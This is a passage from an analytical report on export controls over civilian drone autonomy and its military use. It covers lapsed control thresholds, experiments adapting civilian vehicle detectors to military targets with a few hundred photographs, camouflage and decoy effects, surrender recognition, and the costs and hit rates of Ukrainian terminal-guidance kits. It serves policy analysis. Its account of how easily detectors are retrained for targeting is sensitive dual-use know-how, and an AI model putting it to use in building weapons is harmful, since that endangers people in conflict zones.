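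Software that did qualify needed a licence for export to any country except Canada, and the only other exception was for US government agencies. Braverman and Wong (2020), in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology*, warned that giving a foreign employee access could count as an export, even inside the United States. A mapping company might therefore need a licence to let its own foreign engineers use the software.

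The rule took effect before the public could comment, and industry objected within weeks. *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*, an article by the international optics society SPIE, criticized the rule for not defining "geospatial imagery" or "rotational pattern". SPIE thought officials had probably meant aerial images, but argued that a broad reading could cover software that helps a vehicle locate itself, because cars that build three-dimensional road maps also collect data tied to a location. It added that progress in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement might already exceed the criteria.

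Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce's Export Control on AI Software Causing Confusion, Industry Says* (2020) reported more complaints. Sanjay Kumar, who ran the World Geospatial Industry Council, compared supplying software without AI to "supplying a human body without blood". A trade expert in the car industry said that officials don't really understand what they are covering when they draft such rules, and need industry to tell them. Barbara Ryan, an adviser to the council, found the wording so specific that she suspected the government had one company or country in mind. The Internet Association (2020) objected that the rule covered widely available machine learning and would help foreign competitors overtake American companies.

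These critics had a stake in the rule, and they were predicting harm, since nobody could yet have measured lost sales. Their complaints are also in tension, because a rule written around one product should not affect most firms. Robert Cheetham, who founded the mapping-software company Azavea, told CIO Dive that the rule might matter less than people thought because so much of the work was open source. Both worries may have been justified, since undefined terms can deter a cautious company while open-source tools remain available to everyone, including foreign armies.

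Officials placed the entry in a temporary category that lasts one year, with two possible one-year extensions if the United States proposes the control to an international regime. It did so at Wassenaar in time. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the members did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2021 they had too little time to discuss the proposal. The bureau extended the control in January 2021 and again in January 2022, the second time to January 6, 2023. To extend it further, a senior official had to determine, in a published notice, that doing so served national security or foreign policy.

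No such notice appears in the entry's history. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the regulations checked in June 2026, still shows the entry with the 2023 expiry date and lists no amendment after January 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's own *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* matches it. The table still includes, just above 0D521, an epoxy that hides components from X-rays, whose expiry date passed in November 2016, so an entry's presence there doesn't mean it is in force. Under the terms of 0D521, the software became EAR99, the label for goods that are subject to American export law but not on any control list. End-use rules still apply to it.

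The reason for the failure is not public. The United States had hoped to continue the effort in 2022, but Russia's wartime blocking of new controls began that year and may have stopped this one. Other members may just as well have agreed with the optics society, or the United States may have lost interest in a definition that free software was making obsolete.

### The five thresholds against the three tests

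| Threshold | Do weapons need the capability? | Can civilians do without it? | Is crossing the line costly? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred GPS signal | Those aimed at coordinates do | No | No, once corrections spread | Ended in 2000 |
| Receiver speed limit | Ballistic missiles that use GPS do; small drones don't | Almost all can | Moderately | Still in force |
| Autonomous flight in 9A012 | Only hand-flown weapons do without, and a second criterion covered most of those | In 2007 most could; by 2014 few could | No | Dropped in December 2014 |
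| Thermal cameras above 9 hertz | It helps, especially against moving targets | Many can | No, if the buyer can order from China | Still listed, widely bypassed |
| Image-analysis software (0D521) | Other software can do the job | No, on a broad reading | No | Lapsed in January 2023 |

The speed limit on receivers is the only one of the five thresholds that still does roughly what its drafters intended, and it is the least relevant to small armed drones. Civilian demand explains more of this pattern than ease of evasion does. Programmers can evade the speed limit too, but governments had no reason to abandon it because few legitimate businesses asked them to.

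Five cases can't prove that explanation, because several things happened at once in each. The blurring of GPS ended amid civilian pressure, the spread of signal corrections and a new method of regional denial, and any two of these might have been enough. The software control coincided with a pandemic and then a war. We also can't observe how many more weapons would have hit their targets if civilian GPS had been accurate throughout the 1990s. The record is biased towards failure, because competitors who undercut a control leave evidence such as sales brochures, while buyers it quietly discourages leave none.

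Uncrewed submersibles are the nearest thing to a comparison group for drones. The 2007 European list also covered submersibles without a cable if they were designed to decide a course "without real-time human assistance", almost the same criterion it applied to drones. When the Wassenaar members rewrote the drone entry in December 2014, they deleted four paragraphs from the entry for vessels but kept the one on these submersibles, and the criterion is still on the list. Autonomy is no less useful to civilians under the sea, where radio hardly works and a vehicle without a cable has to steer itself. But submersibles are expensive, few firms make them, and no consumer market ever appeared. The criterion seems to have survived for submersibles because so few people wanted to buy the vehicles it restricted.

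## Experimental evidence: how easily civilian autonomy transfers to military tasks

The history of thresholds doesn't show how much work it takes to turn a civilian capability into a military one, but robotics and computer-vision researchers have measured parts of that work directly. Most of their experiments concern perception, where civilian and military versions differ mainly in training data.

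### Retraining detectors on military vehicles

Researchers usually score an object detector by average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rises when the detector misses fewer objects and raises fewer false alarms. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The lenient version of the score requires an overlap of 50 percent, and the strict version averages the scores at ten thresholds from 50 to 95 percent. If a detector draws a box of the right size, 100 pixels wide, but places it 25 pixels too far to one side, the overlap is 60 percent. That box passes the lenient test and fails seven of the ten strict ones.

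Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested how well civilian detectors work on military footage with no military training. They ran eight families of public detectors on 3,316 frames from 80 videos, filmed at a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. The frames showed people, cars, vans, tanks and other armoured vehicles. Only the project's partners had the footage, so no public model could have been trained on it. The best detector scored 29.3 on the lenient measure, while detectors of that kind score above 70 on the usual benchmark of everyday photographs.

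The team then retrained the detectors on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities. On the aerial military footage, the best detector's score rose from 18.7 to 25.8, and a smaller version's rose from 17.5 to 27.1. Civilian footage shot from the air therefore helped, even though it contained no tanks. But no detector reached 10 on the strict measure for small objects seen from the air, which is how distant vehicles look to a drone.

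Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military footage is still crucial. Their scores may understate how well the detectors find vehicles, because the ground-truth boxes included a tank's gun barrel. Detectors that hadn't been trained on tanks left the barrel out, so they could score lower even when they had found the tank. The team also had to merge all vehicles into one class, so the test doesn't show whether a detector can tell a tank from a van.

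Adapting a civilian detector to military targets takes little military data, at least for easy pictures. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, retrained a detector, first trained on everyday images, to find and name 15 types of military vehicle. With 8 photographs of each type from the web, 120 in all, it scored 62.9 on the lenient measure. With 24 of each, 360 in all, it scored 83.1. When the researchers added artificial images to the 8 real ones, some rendered from 3D models and some made by an image generator, the score reached 82.7, almost the same as with 24 real photographs of each type. If finding and labelling a photograph takes five minutes, 360 of them take 30 hours. Most of the pictures are close-ups, however, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would find a tank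 that fills a few dozen pixels.

Some general models can identify military vehicles without further training on military photographs. Image-text models learn to match pictures with captions from the internet. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested nine of them on 18 types of military vehicle in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*. The best named 88.5 percent of the vehicles correctly, where guessing would get about 6 percent. It has nearly 1.9 billion parameters, which is a lot for a small drone's computer, but a model a twentieth of its size managed 70.5 percent. A mid-sized model went from 55.6 to 93.3 percent after retraining on 16 photographs per type. Naming a vehicle that fills the picture is easier than finding one in a landscape. Defence images are underrepresented in the training data of such models, according to Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues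 (2026) in *Beyond Benchmarks*, but evidently not absent.

Civilian firms use the same retraining method. In *YOLO for Knowledge Extraction from Vehicle Images* (2025), a general detector identified the make of a car correctly 1.8 percent of the time before retraining and 93.7 percent afterwards. A rule against the method would therefore restrict parking operators as well as weapon makers.

These numbers weaken the proposal to control military training data, which depended on the data being scarce. Photographs and video of common military vehicles are on the open web. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) used Telegram, X and YouTube to build a test set of 18,421 frames of military vehicles filmed from drones. Controls might be more effective for footage of small, distant or half-hidden vehicles, where the public detectors failed and a closed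 consortium holds the best footage.

### New terrain, camouflage and decoys

Detectors lose accuracy when the surroundings change. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) notes that even large foundation models do, especially in niche fields. Two experiments measured this loss. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained an infrared vehicle detector on three sets of drone footage and tested it on two others. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles and tested it on vehicles under branches, netting or special camouflage sheets. Both teams tried to recover the lost accuracy with artificial images. The first converted colour photographs of the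 new setting into imitation infrared, and the second used an image editor to add camouflage to its training photographs. All scores in the table use the strict measure.

| Test pictures | Original training | With artificial pictures added | With real pictures of the new setting added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, familiar footage | 63.3 | about 63 | 63.8 |
| Infrared, new footage from a similar viewpoint | 50.8 | 60.1 | 67.5 |
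| Infrared, new footage from much lower flights | 25.6 | 38.4 | 52.3 |
| Military vehicles, no camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 | Not tested |
| Military vehicles, camouflaged | 56.8 | 69.9 | Not tested |

The infrared footage shows ordinary traffic, so the fall from 63.3 to 25.6 happened between civilian datasets. A traffic-monitoring company that starts flying lower has much the same problem as an army that moves to a new front, and the remedy is the same. About 1,000 real infrared images of the new setting doubled the score. Part of the apparent barrier between civilian and military use is therefore just the difference between any two sets of images.

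Camouflage hampered the detector less than the 30-point drop suggests. The vehicles usually stayed visible in the close-up pictures, and the detector mainly struggled to tell one type from another. That matters a great deal to a user who wants to avoid hitting an allied howitzer, but less to one willing to hit any armoured vehicle.

The evidence on decoys is anecdotal. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, reports that Ukrainian decoys routinely trick Russian drone operators into wasting ammunition, and that machine vision has proved even easier to deceive. Russian forces have painted trucks in zebra stripes, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). Todd Humphreys of the laboratory says striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data. The advantage may not last, since Ukraine can photograph striped trucks and train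 on the images. Lohn, Khan and colleagues examined more elaborate laboratory tricks, such as a patterned plastic turtle that a vision program misidentified, in the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They judged such attacks hard to carry out in the field, where armies usually have cheaper ways to hide things.

Detection scores on still images also predict combat performance poorly, and can either understate or overstate it. A detector that finds a truck in only 30 percent of images would find it at least once in ten images 97 percent of the time if its errors were independent, so a mediocre detector could make a usable tracker. But the errors are not independent, because a truck hidden under a tree in one image is likely to be hidden in the next. Still images also leave out vibration, smoke, jamming and an enemy trying to mislead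 the camera. Measuring how often converted drones hit their targets requires field data from Ukraine.

The experiments also do not show what an unskilled person could do. Most of these studies share authors at TNO, a Dutch research institute whose staff build military image recognition professionally, so the studies are not independent of one another and their success does not show that a beginner would succeed. Some of their results suggest problems a beginner could miss. In the study by Liezenga and colleagues, retraining on drone footage improved the best detector's performance on images taken from the air but cut its score on images taken from the ground from 29.7 to 21.9. Van Woerden and colleagues found that retraining only a model's last layer raised its accuracy on clean pictures to well over 80 percent, but when simulated snow covered 30 percent of the picture, its accuracy was 43.1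 percent, compared with 49.1 percent for the original model. A beginner who tested only on clean pictures would think the retraining had worked. General-purpose AI models that write and check code may close some of this gap in skill.

### Following, landing and interception

After the detector finds an object, the drone has to steer by the gap between where the object appears and where it should be. The general method, visual servoing, applies to robots of all kinds. François Chaumette and Seth Hutchinson described it in a well-known 2006 tutorial, and engineers have used it for decades to guide robot arms in factories.

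The same family of methods can make a drone follow a cyclist, land on a moving van or intercept another drone, because the tasks differ mainly in how the target should appear in the camera image. A cyclist should stay centered at a constant size. A landing pad should grow to fill the frame as the drone matches the van's speed. In an interception the target also grows, but the drone does not need to slow down. A university robotics competition in Abu Dhabi has set both of the harder tasks, landing on a moving vehicle in 2017 and taking a ball that hung from another flying drone in 2020. Interception also has a civilian market in airports that want to net intruding drones.

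Landing is in one way more demanding than striking, since the drone has to arrive gently. A parcel drone that can land on a moving van already steers more accurately than a weapon needs to when aimed at a slow truck. Any threshold on steering accuracy low enough to cover the weapon would therefore also cover the parcel drone. Few delivery companies need to catch a fast target that dodges, however, so a limit on speed or agility might separate civilian from military uses there, much as the speed limit on satellite receivers does for ballistic missiles. Such a limit would mostly affect interceptors.

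### Racing without satellite signals

Drone racing tests fast flight under controlled conditions. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their autonomous drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots and set the fastest time. Swift had learned to fly by trial and error in a simulator. According to *MonoRace* (2026), Swift issued the same low-level commands as a human pilot, for thrust and rates of turn, so the software replaced the pilot's judgement as well as manual control.

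Swift raced in an arena with measuring equipment that engineers can use to learn exactly where the drone was and tune its software. Outdoor users don't have this equipment. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that beat professional pilots in an equipped arena and was competitive with a champion in one without the equipment. In April 2025, autonomous drones raced each other in Abu Dhabi, and the best of them then met the best human pilots in a knockout tournament. An autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology, with a single forward camera, won the tournament and beat three former world champions.

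Those drones flew indoors without satellite positioning. Another entrant, described in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), illustrates the composition problem. It combined a camera with a cheap motion sensor and corrected the accumulated error whenever it recognised a gate. It reached 43.2 km/h in the main race and over 59 km/h in a straight-line contest, and took several podium places.

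The gates limit what these results prove about weapons. A racing drone is given the size, appearance and position of every gate, and its mapped course lasts a few minutes. A drone crossing ten kilometres of ploughed fields has no such landmarks, and wind and darkness add difficulties that are absent in a hall. Racing is strong evidence that a drone with small, light equipment can fly fast near known objects without satellite navigation, but much weaker evidence about long flights over unfamiliar ground.

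*MonoRace* calls racing a "proving ground for high-speed perception, state estimation, planning, and control", capabilities that would be equally useful in a weapon programme. In January 2026 the American arms company Anduril announced its own autonomous racing contest, with jobs at the company among the prizes.

### Who may be attacked

Racing and tracking both leave out the most important judgement under the law of war, which is who may be attacked. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that, under the principle of distinction, fighters may attack combatants but not civilians, who keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The law also protects people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. According to DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, nobody may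 attack a person who has expressed an intention to surrender.

Everyday detectors are good at finding people. In the tests by Liezenga and colleagues, people who appeared large in the frame were the only category in which any model scored above 60 on the strict measure. But finding a person doesn't establish that person's status. A soldier lying still in a field may be asleep, unconscious from a wound or aiming a rifle. The law allows an attack on a soldier who is asleep or aiming but forbids one on a soldier unconscious from a wound, and an overhead camera may record the same shape in all three cases.

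Umbrello and Wood (2021) stress in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that whether someone is out of the fight depends on context. Sparrow (2015) argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that recognising surrender is hard for robots, starting with perception. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) reports critics' broader objection that autonomous weapons cannot read the subtle cues that separate civilians, fighters and people trying to surrender.

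*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) is more hopeful and rates the recognition of protected symbols and basic signs of surrender as "easy to difficult, but not impossible". It demonstrates the easy end with a standard detector that finds the markings on a military hospital's tents and trucks. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposed recognising protected people from their posture, using videos from the internet, but had yet to collect the data. Surrender is harder to recognise than a red cross on a tent, which is a fixed shape painted to be seen, because surrender is an intention that frightened people express in many ways.

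Experiments on surrender are scarce, so the best evidence comes from neighbouring problems. In *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026), a drone obeyed arm gestures from one authorised person. Six of its behaviours appeared only in flight. With the better of two methods, it scored 0.777 out of 1 on the gesture for "forward" but 0.336 on the one for "back", because the software could not locate the person's limbs accurately enough to tell similar poses apart. The users were cooperating and making agreed signals that the drone was set up to detect.

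The drone also had to decide whose gestures to obey. When it decided afresh on every image, it switched between modes 78.5 times a minute. The designers made it slower to change, which cut the rate to 15.7, but it then accepted an impostor in 5.6 percent of the images that showed one, up from none. Software that classed people as combatants would face the same trade-off between keeping its decisions stable and correcting wrong ones quickly.

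Hostile intent may be easier to detect from movement than from appearance. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studies how a port or ship could pick out uncrewed attack boats among harmless traffic. A physical disguise could defeat the camera check. A check on how fast a boat was closing on the protected site flagged 94 to 95 percent of disguised attackers that came straight in at 15 to 20 knots. Combined with a second check on speed, it also flagged 12.3 percent of recreational traffic. If 200 pleasure boats pass in a day, that is about 25 false alarms, which is tolerable if the response is a radio call but not if it is a shot. The attack runs were simulated and added to real traffic records, so real attackers might be harder to detect.

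Target discrimination looks like the best place in the autonomy stack for a capability-level control, because farmers and film crews have no use for the complete function, software that sorts people into combatants and civilians. The case for controlling its components is weaker, since gesture control, rescue work and fall alarms for elderly people all need software that recognizes posture.

The main weakness of controlling the ability to distinguish civilians from fighters is that careless users can do without it, as they can without telling military trucks from civilian ones. A strict control could therefore deny that ability to an army trying to spare civilians while leaving a militia's cruder weapon unaffected. Recognising vehicle types is different, since an army with its own tanks needs to know whose tank it has found. Civilian demand for this is low and military demand is high, but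 a few hundred photographs were enough to adapt a civilian system to the task.

### Models that resist retraining

Because retraining is so easy, some researchers have tried to build the control into the model itself. *SOPHON* (2024) proposes "non-fine-tunable learning", where fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a new task. Before releasing a model, its developer simulates somebody retraining it for a forbidden task and adjusts the weights so that the retraining works poorly. The developer alternates this with ordinary training on the permitted task to preserve the model's performance on it. If the method works, a company could publish a detector that sorts fruit as well as before but is a poor starting point for forbidden tasks.

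The researchers tested the method on image classification and image generation, with seven restricted tasks and six model designs. They then tried to undo the protection with three fine-tuning methods and five optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Retraining a protected model took about as much training as building a new one from scratch, or more. This would matter for the detectors described above, which learned to recognise military vehicles from a few hundred photographs only because they had already been trained on other images. Training from scratch takes far more images. However, defences of this type have generally proved fragile when other researchers tried retraining procedures that the designers had not anticipated.

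Even a durable version would leave large gaps. Capable detectors without this protection are already public, and a weapon maker can start from one of those. The developer also has to specify the forbidden task and have examples of it, and tanks look enough like bulldozers that impairing tank detection might also impair bulldozer detection. The method acts only when somebody retrains the model, so it does not restrict the image-text model that named 88.5 percent of military vehicles without retraining, or a user who needs only the label "truck", which every civilian traffic detector already has.

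## Field evidence: converted drones in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine use civilian drone technology amid the jamming, smoke and deliberate concealment that laboratory tests leave out. Ukraine produced about four million drones and other robotic systems in 2025 and is on course for five to six million in 2026, according to *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, Council on Foreign Relations). Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, attributes 95 percent of battlefield strikes to drones (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

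Most of these drones became weapons without any AI. The typical FPV drone is closely related to the racing drone, but it carries an explosive charge and a pilot steers it into the target by hand. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study based on dozens of interviews, reports that units turn the same airframe into a one-way weapon, a bomber, a reconnaissance craft or a radio relay by changing what it carries. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI enhancements, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones its factories built that year.

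### How a kit takes over the final approach

Jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach a target, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025), which summarises a report by the technology writer David Hambling. A hill or a line of trees can also block the signal as a drone dives towards a road, breaking up the picture when the pilot needs it most.

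A terminal-guidance kit is a guidance board like the one described earlier, sometimes sold with its own camera. The pilot flies the drone by radio until the target appears on screen, then marks it. The board finds the same object in each new image and keeps steering towards it even if the radio link fails. The October 2025 Kyiv Independent article *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this to the focus tracking that good cameras have had for years.

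The drone flies alone for only about 16 seconds, the time it takes to cover 450 metres at 100 km/h. A truck travelling at 54 km/h moves more than 240 metres in that time, so the software has to follow the truck and can't just fly to where the pilot saw it.

Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels and can lose the target when it drives into shadow. Newer ones use a neural network trained to recognise vehicles and people, so they can find the target again as the light changes. The pilot still chooses the target, but the software can then shift the drone's aim to an object it recognises. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that his system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he marked a point some way from a car, the system would shift its aim to the car (Hunder's *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025)).

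Makers also add functions that keep the pilot involved. A module from the Ukrainian company Dwarf Engineering has a cruise mode, which holds the drone's course while the pilot moves a sight around the screen, and a command that cancels the attack, according to Mezha's *Ukrainian Dwarf Engineering presented a universal auto-guidance module for FPV drones*. The pilot can cancel the attack only while the link to the drone lasts.

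### Who supplies the kits and what they cost

The best-documented kit is the TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian start-up The Fourth Law. It guides an FPV drone over the final 400 to 500 metres, and about 20 brigades were using it by late 2025, according to Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which draws on *Le Monde* reporting. TAF Drones, another Ukrainian manufacturer, makes a module called Last Mile. According to the company's figures, published in Militarnyi's *Mass Production of Last Mile Drone Homing Modules Will Be Launched*, it can lock onto a stationary target at up to 500 metres but a moving one at only up to 150 metres, at target speeds of up to 60 km/h.

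Foreign money funded Ukraine's supply of Auterion's Skynode modules. Militarnyi mentions a plan to deliver tens of thousands of them, and DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) puts the Pentagon's spending on one version, Skynode S, at $50 million. If both reports concern the same supply and it came to 30,000 modules, each would have cost about $1,700. That is several times the price of a basic FPV drone, though the comparison isn't quite fair because Skynode is a more general flight computer.

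Russian units have built their own converted drones. A Ukrainian drone battalion commander took apart a Russian FPV drone that had crashed under jamming before its operator could lock on to anything. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech*, a hobby computer that costs $120 to $150 did the image processing. The commander put the computer's price at a third of the cost of an ordinary FPV drone.

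The price of the TFL-1 is less certain. The Fourth Law and the drone maker Vyriy announced in September 2025 that a complete Vyriy-10 drone with the module would cost $448, about 10 percent more than without it (Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*). That implies the drone alone costs $407 and the module $41. Other reports give higher prices for the module, and the table shows what each would add to a $407 drone.

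| Kit | Reported price | Increase in the cost of the drone |
|---|---|---|
| TFL-1, from the makers' 10 percent | about $41 | 10 percent |
| TFL-1, Velhan | $50 to $100 | 12 to 25 percent |
| TFL-1, Kyiv Independent | about $70 | 17 percent |
| TFL-1, Steckler | $300 | 74 percent |
| Hobby computer in the captured Russian drone | $120 to $150 | 33 percent, by the battalion commander's estimate |

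The $300 figure comes from Steckler's 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. The module inside a $448 drone can't cost that much, since that would leave $148 for everything else, but $300 might be the price of a later or more capable version.

Whichever price is right, the kit doesn't need to work very well to be worth buying. Suppose one in five unaided drones hits its target. A kit that adds 10 percent to the price of a drone then pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 20 to 22 percent. A kit that adds a third has to raise it to 27 percent, and one at Steckler's price to 35 percent. If the kit at least doubles the hit rate, as its makers claim, it is worth buying at any price below $407, the cost of a second drone. An export control that only made kits somewhat more expensive would therefore not deter an army from buying them.

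These prices exclude development costs. The Fourth Law spent nearly two years on the TFL-1. CSIS found that Ukrainian firms cut their costs by starting from open-source vision software and training small models on small datasets, some from their own combat footage and some from social media. Firms pay for development before they make the first copy, as with the hypothetical add-on that cost $90,000 to write.

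### Hit rates from makers, soldiers and analysts

In the most widely quoted result, CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful engagements from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so that a target took one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Soldiers learned to use the systems in half an hour to a day. But the numbers came from interviews with officers and manufacturers, and CSIS noted that precision was not very high, because Ukrainian forces expected the drone to arrive within a "reasonable radius" of the target. A strike on the front of a tank may count as a success even if it does little damage.

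The Fourth Law's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, claims the TFL-1 makes drones two to four times as effective. He also told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's preliminary results showed effectiveness rising from 20 to 80 percent. Soldiers who used the module reported mixed results. At one frontline unit, all of the first ten launches hit, including some where terrain blocked the radio. The 412th Nemesis brigade bought 100 modules, and one of its pilots said roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded.

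Both samples are too small to establish much. A weapon that hits 80 percent of the time will hit ten out of ten in about one of every nine ten-shot trials, so a perfect first trial is unsurprising. Ten hits in 20 attempts are consistent with a true hit rate from about 30 to 70 percent. Nobody has published a controlled comparison in which the same crews attack similar targets with and without the kit.

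The largest claims also imply that the kit does more than defeat jamming. Suppose jamming brings down half of all drones and 20 percent of launches hit. If a kit defeated all jamming and the drones it saved hit as often as the rest, the hit rate would double to 40 percent. To reach 80 percent, the kit would also have to correct bad aim and cope with lost video. That could happen with novice pilots, and the commander who examined the Russian drone expected such equipment to make beginners as effective as experienced operators. Such a gain is less plausible for experts. A commander in Ukraine's National Guard, known as Michael, said that a skilled pilot with a well-adjusted drone could reach 80 percent without AI. His own unit's tests of automatic targeting were "quite inconclusive".

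Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, later told the Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing drove much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. Vyriy's chief executive, Oleksii Babenko, complained in early 2025 that machine vision was developing more slowly than expected, but by September he was calling AI target detection "a truly effective strike tool". The technology may well have improved in those months, but his company had also started selling it.

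### The evidence that the revolution had not arrived

Early results were poor. In 2024 Breaking Defense reported that after more than four months of testing at the front, neither side's AI drones seemed to have had a measurable effect. An analysis of combat videos suggested that Russia had switched off the AI guidance on its Lancet, a purpose-built one-way attack drone. Another video, from January 2024, showed a Lancet lock on to an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment into a pile of debris.

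*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), describes the Lancet video and sets out the sceptical case. ISW, a Washington think tank that tracks the war from public evidence, found that neither army was using AI drones at scale by early June 2025. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years said it was still "raw". He said terminal guidance normally worked on long-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

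ISW also explained that a working tracker might not be enough, because Russia placed its jammers along the front line rather than beside the likely targets. Drones could therefore lose contact soon after launch, before they were close enough for the pilot to mark a target. On a 20-kilometre flight, a kit that takes over for the final 500 metres covers 2.5 percent of the distance, and the drone needs some other way to get through the rest.

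Both armies found that fibre-optic cable was a simpler solution to jamming. The drone unreels a thin cable that carries the picture and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. ISW observed both sides turning to fibre-optic drones because machine vision was taking too long.

Fitting the kits was also slow. Drones differ in size, components and software, so engineers had to integrate and calibrate a module for each model, which Mezha names as one of the problems that kept the technology from mass use. Dwarf Engineering says its module shortens the job by analysing how a particular drone behaves. In Euromaidan Press' 2026 article *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes systems that navigate by matching terrain, said that the neural network is "one piece of 35 other things that need to work well".

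An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told the same outlet that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, including tanks in open fields. Michael had trouble unless the target stood out clearly from its background, and summer foliage made detection harder. According to ISW's Kateryna Stepanenko, Russian crews also learned to disguise their equipment, painting their aircraft and laying tyres on them so that they would match a drone's stored image less closely.

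Distance explains many of these failures. With the 640-pixel camera described earlier, a six-metre truck is about 31 pixels long at 150 metres and a 9-pixel smudge at 500 metres. This fits the gap between Last Mile's two ranges, since software can track a stationary smudge more easily than one moving through traffic. A programmer with the National Guard likewise complained that detection becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels across, and that good thermal cameras are expensive.

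### What changed by late 2026

Some of ISW's June 2025 account is now out of date. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on larger fixed-wing drones. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) reports that a second manufacturer began selling an FPV drone with the TFL-1 built in, and that the drone had official approval for large-scale purchase by April 2026. Because the module is fitted at the factory, it no longer has to be calibrated at the front. The Fourth Law says it can make hundreds of thousands of modules and drone systems a month (UNITED24 Media, *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone*), though actual deliveries may be lower.

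Azhnyuk predicted in September 2025 that most drones at the front would have similar autonomy within six to nine months. That forecast looks too optimistic. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth. A drone on a cable can also carry a tracker, but it needs one much less. Steckler (August 2026) found that many FPV drones now include some AI, but that its abilities remain limited and most of these drones are only as effective as their pilots.

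The clearest advance is in drones that fly much further. The Hornet, an American fixed-wing weapon with a range of more than 200 km, can detect, track and engage targets by itself using its optical system. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, Janes, 2026). Horowitz and colleagues put the production cost at under $10,000 each. The maker, Perennial Autonomy, grew out of a venture founded by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt.

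Outside analysts can confirm the trend but not the totals. RBC-Ukraine reported that ISW used public images to locate 41 Ukrainian medium-range strikes in January 2026, 61 in February and 115 in March. A July commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, cites 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. Ten thousand Hornets in three months is about 110 a day, while 130 strikes in a month is about four. Dividing strikes by drones does not give a hit rate, because the counts cover different months and kinds of target, and analysts can count only strikes that somebody filmed and published.

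No independent hit rate exists for any of the newer systems. The German company Helsing gave no rate when the broadcaster DW asked about its HX-2 attack drone in April 2026. Helsing had said that too few of the drones had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment.

National statistics also don't show whether hit rates improved, or how much of any improvement came from terminal guidance. *Дрони стали головною зброєю* ("Drones Have Become the Main Weapon"; Shpodareva, 2026) reports Fedorov's announcement in June 2026 that drone units had hit more than 800,000 verified targets since January. At the expected rate of production, Ukraine would have built 2.4 to 2.8 million drones and robots in that time, or about three for each verified target. That is better than the one hit in five to ten launches that CSIS heard about before the kits arrived. But the target count includes hits by bombers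 that fly many missions and by cable-guided and hand-flown drones, and the production figure includes machines that don't attack anything.

### Hobby autopilots in combat

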